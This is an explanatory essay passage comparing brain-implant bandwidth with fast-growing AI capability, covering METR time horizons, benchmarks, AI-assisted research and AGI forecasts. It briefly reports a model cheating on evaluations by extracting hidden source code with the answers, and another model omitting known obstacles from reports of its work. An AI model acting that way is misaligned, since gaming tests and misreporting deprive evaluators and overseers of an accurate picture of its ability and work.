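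Stimulation works the other way round, with a small current making nearby neurons fire. In a visual implant, each electrode may make the person see a flash of light, and many flashes together form a crude picture. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of how much information people process, Zheng and Meister (2024) note that after decades of work on electrodes in the eye, every patient was still legally blind. Holz and colleagues (2025) had better results with a newer retinal chip, PRIMA, which let most of the people they tested after a year read more letters on an eye chart, though their sight was still far from normal.

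Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, or roughly 100 million for each electrode. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres deep, usually in a single area. Going deeper risks more damage, and scar tissue weakens the signal over time, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*.

Electrodes can also slip out of place. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, 80 to 85% of the electrodes failed. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported Musk's estimate that about 400 were giving signals in the second patient. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's announcements, says that the changes Neuralink made after Arbaugh's electrodes slipped improved the signal in 18 of the 20 participants who followed him.

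### What participants can do

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes the best-documented typing result, from two people with paralysis. They tried to move their fingers as if using an ordinary keyboard, and a decoder turned the attempts into letters. A language model then corrected the sentence based on which words usually occur together. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Both used the device where they lived, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

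Neuralink claims that participants reach up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving ten fingers, each assigned a letter. The figure comes from the company's own announcement, so it is weaker evidence than a published paper that reports an error rate.

The BrainGate research consortium reported on a man with a speech implant who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. According to *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability*, by the rival implant maker Paradromics, he used the implant at home for nearly two years, and it decoded the words he was trying to say with over 99% accuracy and no researchers present. An earlier speech implant reached 62 words a minute, according to Zheng and Meister's review. Neuralink's VOICE trial has a target of 140, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

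Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a target may appear in any of 1,024 squares, a correct click conveys 10 bits, because ten such questions can identify the square. Neuralink says healthy people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and one participant, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

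Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15% of his electrodes working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. If that is right, about 150 electrodes and a good decoder are enough to match a computer mouse. Neuralink is now training decoders on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. In one experiment, its engineers moved a decoding model from one participant to another and kept 99% of its settings fixed. The model still beat the second participant's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

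None of these trials could show that an implant raises ability above normal, because they enrolled people who had lost movement or speech. Nick's score comes closest, but beating the average mouse user at clicking targets doesn't show better memory or reasoning. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the start-up Merge Labs, told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". The hardware may well be the same, but users start with very different abilities. Typing 22 words a minute greatly helps someone who can't move or speak, but a skilled typist would lose about 100 words a minute by switching to the same device. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* mentions that the faster typist in the 2026 study can still speak, so dictation might be quicker even for that person.

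### Neuralink and its rivals

Neuralink is the best-known company in the field, but its device is still experimental. The company had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the American regulator allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which is meant to support an application for approval. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether patients with ALS can control digital devices and whether the implant is safe long-term. The company says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. It plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

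Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million for a different method. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the aim as "much higher bandwidth" in a safe device that would let anyone interact with AI. The founders want to read the brain with ultrasound, which penetrates many centimetres and can resolve details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of cortex that wide holds dozens of neurons, so ultrasound alone would blur them together. The company therefore hopes to add proteins that make each neuron's activity easier to detect.

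Those proteins would probably require gene therapy, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. R&D World adds that imaging through the skull loses resolution. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing Nature, says the technology will take decades to develop.

Other companies want to avoid surgery. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound. A month earlier, Kurzweil had become an adviser to Subsense, which wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic cap would control. The idea resembles the tiny brain robots he recommended in 2001. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the cap on display as a nonfunctional mock-up and the research as preclinical, with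 some experiments on mice.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for Neuralink is that people think much faster than they can type or talk, so a direct link would let them keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second. Their calculation for a skilled typist is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

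A character of English carries only about one bit because readers can often guess the next letter. Differences that don't affect the text, such as how hard the typist strikes a key, don't count. The same formula puts typing and speech on one scale:

| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Finger-typing implant, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing, company claim | 40 | 3.3 |
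| Earlier speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's VOICE target | 140 | 12 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

The estimate of 10 bits a second is rough. The measurements that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech in 17 languages at 39. But even a fivefold error would be tiny compared with the gap between behaviour and sensory input. The light-detecting cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times the estimate for behaviour.

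A typical American home downloads about 262 million bits a second, according to Zimmer (2024) in the New York Times. That is about 26 million times the human rate, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in useful thought, because the home figure includes every bit, however predictable, while the human figure includes only what is relevant to the task.

Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Neuralink's best cursor-control scores are consistent with that prediction, although having to aim at targets may separately limit the rate.

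Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants would do little for healthy people. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises his argument that surgery carries substantial health risks, that existing ways of getting information in and out of the brain are hard to improve on, and that the brain probably has other bottlenecks. A screen already gives people more information than they can absorb, and faster delivery wouldn't help them understand it.

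Bostrom also doubted that people could download ideas from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Neuralink has transferred a decoder between participants, which suggests that some signals for movement follow similar patterns in different people. This is little evidence about concepts, because there is no equivalent of a cursor's movement for checking whether a concept has been translated correctly.

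Matt Angle of Paradromics replies to Zheng and Meister in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture even though the number plate it reads takes up only a few bytes. He points out that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, not hear a description of them. Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither shows that a healthy person would think or decide faster with one.

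### Reaching thought before speech

A stronger reply to Bostrom is that an implant might read thoughts before a person has put them into words. All the measured rates come from people physically performing set tasks, so they could leave out a faster stream of plans or meanings. Jiang (2026) is otherwise sceptical of such hopes, but treats the size of that stream as an open empirical question in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*

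Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests offer some evidence that slow hands are not the main limit on human output. Competitors study the cube first and then solve it without looking, and they usually spend about as long studying it as turning it. In one record, memorising the cube took about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, which is close to a typist's rate. The test measures what people take in and remember, though, and private thought might be faster.

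Much of what an implant could detect would not be meant as communication. The brain may activate several candidate words at once, and people often prepare an action and then cancel it. Jiang argues that decoded activity becomes communication only when the person selects and confirms it, which takes time. Predictive software can save some of that time by suggesting the likely next word. It could save more by acting without confirmation, but then the software would be making part of the choice.

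Sending skills into the brain would be harder still. A pianist's ability depends on the player's own hands, hearing and corrections learned through practice, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another's brain wouldn't transfer it.

In 2001, Kurzweil proposed more than a faster link: tiny robots would add trillions of connections between neurons, enlarging the part of the mind that thinks. The ten-bit estimate describes unmodified brains and might not apply to such a person. But Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation of why people pursue only one line of thought at a time. A realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. Since a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to cause the bottleneck, nobody knows what an implant would have to add.

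### A brain that is mostly machine

Kurzweil expected even these robots to keep people level with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of this century. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would eventually be "99.999…% nonbiological".

The arithmetic behind that number is simple. Suppose neurons and attached computers start with equal computing power, the neurons stay the same and the computers double theirs every T years. After t years the biological share is

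1 / (1 + 2^(t/T)).

If T is two years, the biological share falls to about 3% after ten years and 0.001% after 33. Starting with a computer a thousand times weaker than the brain would delay this by only about 20 years. The result depends on computers continuing to improve and becoming part of the person's thinking. A phone already gives its owner access to a data centre, but nobody counts the data centre as part of the owner's brain, and an implant that carried 10 bits a second wouldn't change that.

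With a dense enough connection, Moravec would probably be right about computing power, but computing power isn't the same as control. The founder of a large company does a tiny share of its work and can still run it, as long as she can overrule her managers. The biological part of a hybrid would have trouble doing the same because it is slow. Someone who answered ten yes-or-no questions every second would settle 36,000 in an hour, while the attached computers might make millions of choices. The biological part could set general aims and veto a few decisions, but it would have to leave the rest to the machine.

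An implant that made people think as fast as AI would therefore move most of their thinking onto chips. If the person survived the change, this would be a gradual migration of people to machines. Philosophers debate whether the person would survive by imagining neurons replaced one at a time. If Moravec's figure were right, the remaining neurons would contribute only a thousandth of one per cent of the hybrid's computing power.

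## How fast is machine capability growing?

Since 2024, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems can finish, measured in hours of work, has doubled roughly every three to four months. The claimed IQ gain from embryo selection took about seven years to double, though IQ points and hours of work are not directly comparable. Researchers disagree about how far the growth in AI capability extends beyond problems whose answers a program can check. The best systems do much worse on the everyday work that staff at AI companies give them.

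### Measuring ability by the length of a task

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed it to express AI ability in human terms. Kwa and colleagues work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the (geometric) average of their successful times becomes the task's length. The AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's success to task length. One way to write the curve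 is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in early 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be 1, and the model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks.

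The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and reliability varies widely between tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's post of the same title (2025) suggests that length matters because AI systems seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If its error rate halves to 0.5%, it will complete a 138-step task equally often. Real systems recover from some mistakes, but the example shows how modest gains in reliability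 can double the length of task a system can complete.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
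| GPT-6 Astra (new set of tasks) | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated them in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake and lowered its recent values by up to a fifth, so the later of these five are somewhat high.

The measured pace depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which multiplies it by 3.6 in a year. For models since 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and for models since 2024 every 89 days, which would multiply it by 17 in a year. The pace also depends on the tasks used. The older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new tasks shortened this to 131 days because they lowered the estimated horizon for GPT-4 and raised it for recent models such as GPT-5.

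The measurements also became less certain as the models improved. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to about 12. By the time of Mythos Preview, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

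Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

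In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that used much longer tasks. According to The Information's account of the results, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. This doubling time is probably a better guide than the 89-day figure, because the older tasks could barely measure the strongest models.

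### An index and a puzzle test

The research institute Epoch AI measures progress differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In simplified form, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the scores together lets Epoch compare an old model that sat only easy tests with a new one that sat only hard ones. As with IQ, the scale has no true zero.

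GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 13 months later. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 3.7 to 4.3 months, which fits the recent METR trend.

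The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely mainly on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra 170 points for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

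Within months, a benchmark can go from almost impossible for AI models to almost too easy to be useful. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that when it launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

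Astra also needed about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the puzzles are closed and predictable, and the foundation doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. A benchmark saturates when the best models approach the maximum score. Scores on it then tend to flatten even if the models are still improving, so researchers have to write a harder one.

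### Work outside the tests

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out work over many steps. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

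Naam calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. He estimates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these task lengths by 33 and 41 times, respectively. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI, at the same success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The published percentages allow a rough check on his claim. If each task is treated as having the middle length of its range, fitting a curve by METR's method gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours by the autumn. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because there are only two data points for each date, but they suggest that agents learned to complete many more long tasks while still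 often failing on short ones.

The benchmarks may still be accurate about what they measure, despite the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would finish the same work sooner. Naam allows for a tenfold difference from this cause, but the gap is still larger. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the success rate understates the improvement.

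Other tests of real work support Naam's main point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index. METR's November update also included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments.

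An 80% success rate is also too low for much paid work. If the curve for Mythos Preview held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. Nobody can verify that yet. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace from a lower starting point, but the OpenAI figures give some reason to doubt this.

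The METR tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require working with other people. A system left unsupervised for that long must also report honestly on what went wrong. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review by Zvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than the older GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. None of the measures described here tests physical skill, so a system with top scores on all of them might still be unable to do manual tasks such as changing a tyre.

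### What drives the growth and what may slow it

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its outputs improve. More computing power allows a larger model to learn from more data. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) of Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this amount halves about every eight months. Together, the two trends have the same effect as multiplying computing by roughly 11 to 14 each year.

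Reinforcement learning is a newer source of progress, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best when a program can check the answer, which helps explain why coding and mathematics improved so quickly. A dramatic example is the claim that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Even a correct proof would be little evidence of how well the model handles work that no program can check.

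Companies also spend more on running models after training. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent computing a day at the company's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost $600,000, more than most researchers earn. A system that can do a job may therefore still cost too much to use for it.

Training costs may limit the growth of machine capability before physics does. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of such a run would rise from $1 billion to about $80 billion in five years. Few investors could pay for that unless the systems brought in very large revenues.

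Electricity supply and chip production are slower to expand than software. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) concluded that training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power supply and chip production as the tightest constraints. Chip production includes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a processor and supplies it with data. Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage could slow growth even if money were plentiful.

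Efficiency gains counteract these limits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. That comparison covers one benchmark and comes from the seller. If it holds more generally, a fixed supply of electricity and chips could support much more AI work every year.

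### AI research done by AI

AI systems now help to build their successors, so each advance could speed up the next. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic told METR its research advances mainly with help from AI, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. There are signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

Handing a quarter of the work to AI need not speed up the whole by much. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is

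1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if AI finished that quarter instantly, research would go only 1.33 times faster, because people would still have to do the other three quarters. The speedup could be larger if AI also helps people with their share. Anthropic's own estimates remained below a doubling. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more. A later card estimated it at 1.7 times.

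METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. It gave little weight to polls in which staff estimated that they worked up to 12 times faster.

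Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Zvi notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and then a return to the old pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. A moderate speed-up from AI seems likely, but a doubling is much less certain.

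METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tested the effect more directly. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random, to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured result. It also compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

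Choosing which experiments are worth running may be harder to automate. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iXBT. But in a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's members for three months to keep access to AI agents.

For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. METR saw no strong obstacle at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

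### Neurons and chips

Machines outperform the brain on almost every hardware measure below. The figures are approximate. The figure for the brain's memory is based on an assumed 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, each storing 4.7 bits. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated the number of bits per synapse from a rat's brain.

| Property | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 100 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
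| Switching rate | up to a few hundred firings a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Memory | about 60 terabytes, fixed by the skull | expandable by adding more hardware |
| Copying | each person has to learn again | a trained model copies as a file |
| Power | about 20 watts | 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |

Transistors, the basic components of a chip, switch about ten million times faster than neurons, but this exaggerates the machine's advantage. A neuron can combine thousands of inputs before it fires, which is much more complex than what a transistor does, and the brain runs all its neurons in parallel. The more important difference is probably that a trained model can be copied. A company can run it on every suitable chip it owns, whereas each new surgeon has to learn as much as the last.

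The human brain still uses less power than AI chips. One H100, a chip introduced in 2022, draws as much power as 35 brains, and large models need several such chips. The gap can be smaller when measured by energy per finished task. A person who spends eight hours on a job uses about 160 watt-hours in the brain alone. Eight H100s running for an hour use 5,600 watt-hours, but if they serve 100 users at once, each user's share is 56. The comparison depends on how many chips the model needs, how long it runs and how many people share it.

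Chips have much more room to improve before they reach physical limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses roughly 250 million times that for each arithmetic operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would still use about 250,000 times the minimum energy. Engineers may never get close to the limit, since they also have to move data, remove heat and correct errors. Neurons face tighter limits because their signals depend on charged atoms crossing membranes. Genetic selection could favour better-organised brains, but nerve signals would still travel far slower than light.

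## Would genetically enhanced people grow up in time to keep pace?

If parents choose an embryo in late 2026, the child will be born in the summer of 2027 and could begin research work around 2050. A prodigy who skipped much of their education might start in 2045. Better genetics may make the child more capable but won't shorten childhood much, so whether enhanced people keep pace depends mainly on how far machines advance in the meantime. Forecasters' dates for the main milestones range from 2027 to the end of the century.

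### The child's age at each forecast

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two median dates for this as of April 2026: mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

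The group moved its forecasts forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. This means a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

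Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, had a median date of 2033 for the first general AI system in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). By July, the median was October 2032. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass for human in a long conversation with expert judges, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car.

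AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey of people who had published in leading AI venues. In December 2024, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The median in 2016 was 2061. On a separate question, about when machines could automate every occupation, the median was 2098. These answers are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

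The slowest recent forecast of AGI is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

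| Milestone | Median date | Child's age | Years of delay needed to reach 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | newborn | 23 |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | mid-2028 | 1 | 22 |
| Automated Coder (Lifland, April 2026) | mid-2030 | 3 | 20 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 | 5 | 17 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task (surveyed researchers) | 2042 | about 15 | 8 |
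| AGI (superforecasters, if before 2100) | 2047 | about 20 | 3 |
| AGI (expert panel, if before 2100) | 2050 | about 23 | 0 |
| Every occupation automatable (surveyed researchers) | 2098 | about 71 | 0 |

Some of these dates differ only because they refer to different milestones. AI could replace programmers in 2028 and still not outperform top lawyers and accountants until 2050. But the forecasters also disagree. The expert panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give a higher chance of something very similar before 2028.

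Neither group's record settles the matter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that all had moved earlier in recent years, but none was especially reliable. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In December 2025 it expected AI to code autonomously only in the 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

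The November update depends heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They then projected forward in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these projections start from the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Infobae, METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

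In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows AI down, though, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. This dispute hardly matters for the enhanced child, who will be only seven even if superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2034.

### How slow would AI have to be?

Time horizons give another way to date the race. Kokotajlo thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person about a year. A work-year is roughly 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings needed from a horizon of h hours is

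n = log₂(2,000 / h).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.4 doublings short of a work-year. Those doublings would take 2.5 years at four months each, or 4.3 years at seven months each, the pace METR first measured. If each doubling took about 39 months, the horizon would not reach a work-year until 2050. It would then be growing by a factor of 1.24 a year, compared with 3.3 at seven months per doubling and 8 at four.

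The starting point makes little difference. Kokotajlo required an 80% success rate, not 50%, so the table includes Claude Mythos Preview's lower 80% horizon. It also includes one working week, the length of task that GPT-6 Astra can manage.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to a work-year | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each | Doubling time needed for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | 39 months |
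| 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | mid-2028 | end of 2029 | 50 months |
| 4 hours at 80% success, spring 2026 | 9.0 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 | 32 months |

A gradual slowdown would have to be severe for the child to grow up in time. Even if the next doubling from 40 hours took 3.6 months and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the horizon would reach a work-year in the early 2040s, when the child would be about 14.

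These dates are estimates of when AI could finish software tasks of a certain length, which is only a stand-in for intelligence. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) notes that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Requiring a higher success rate can also shorten the time horizon drastically. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A person who spends a year on a project also learns from it and often changes its aim, so a year of work may need abilities that no collection of shorter tasks measures.

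The trend could also slow if chips, electricity or money run short, or the doubling time could shorten if AI speeds up AI research. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first report had only six data points for the faster pace since 2024. Later models confirmed that pace.

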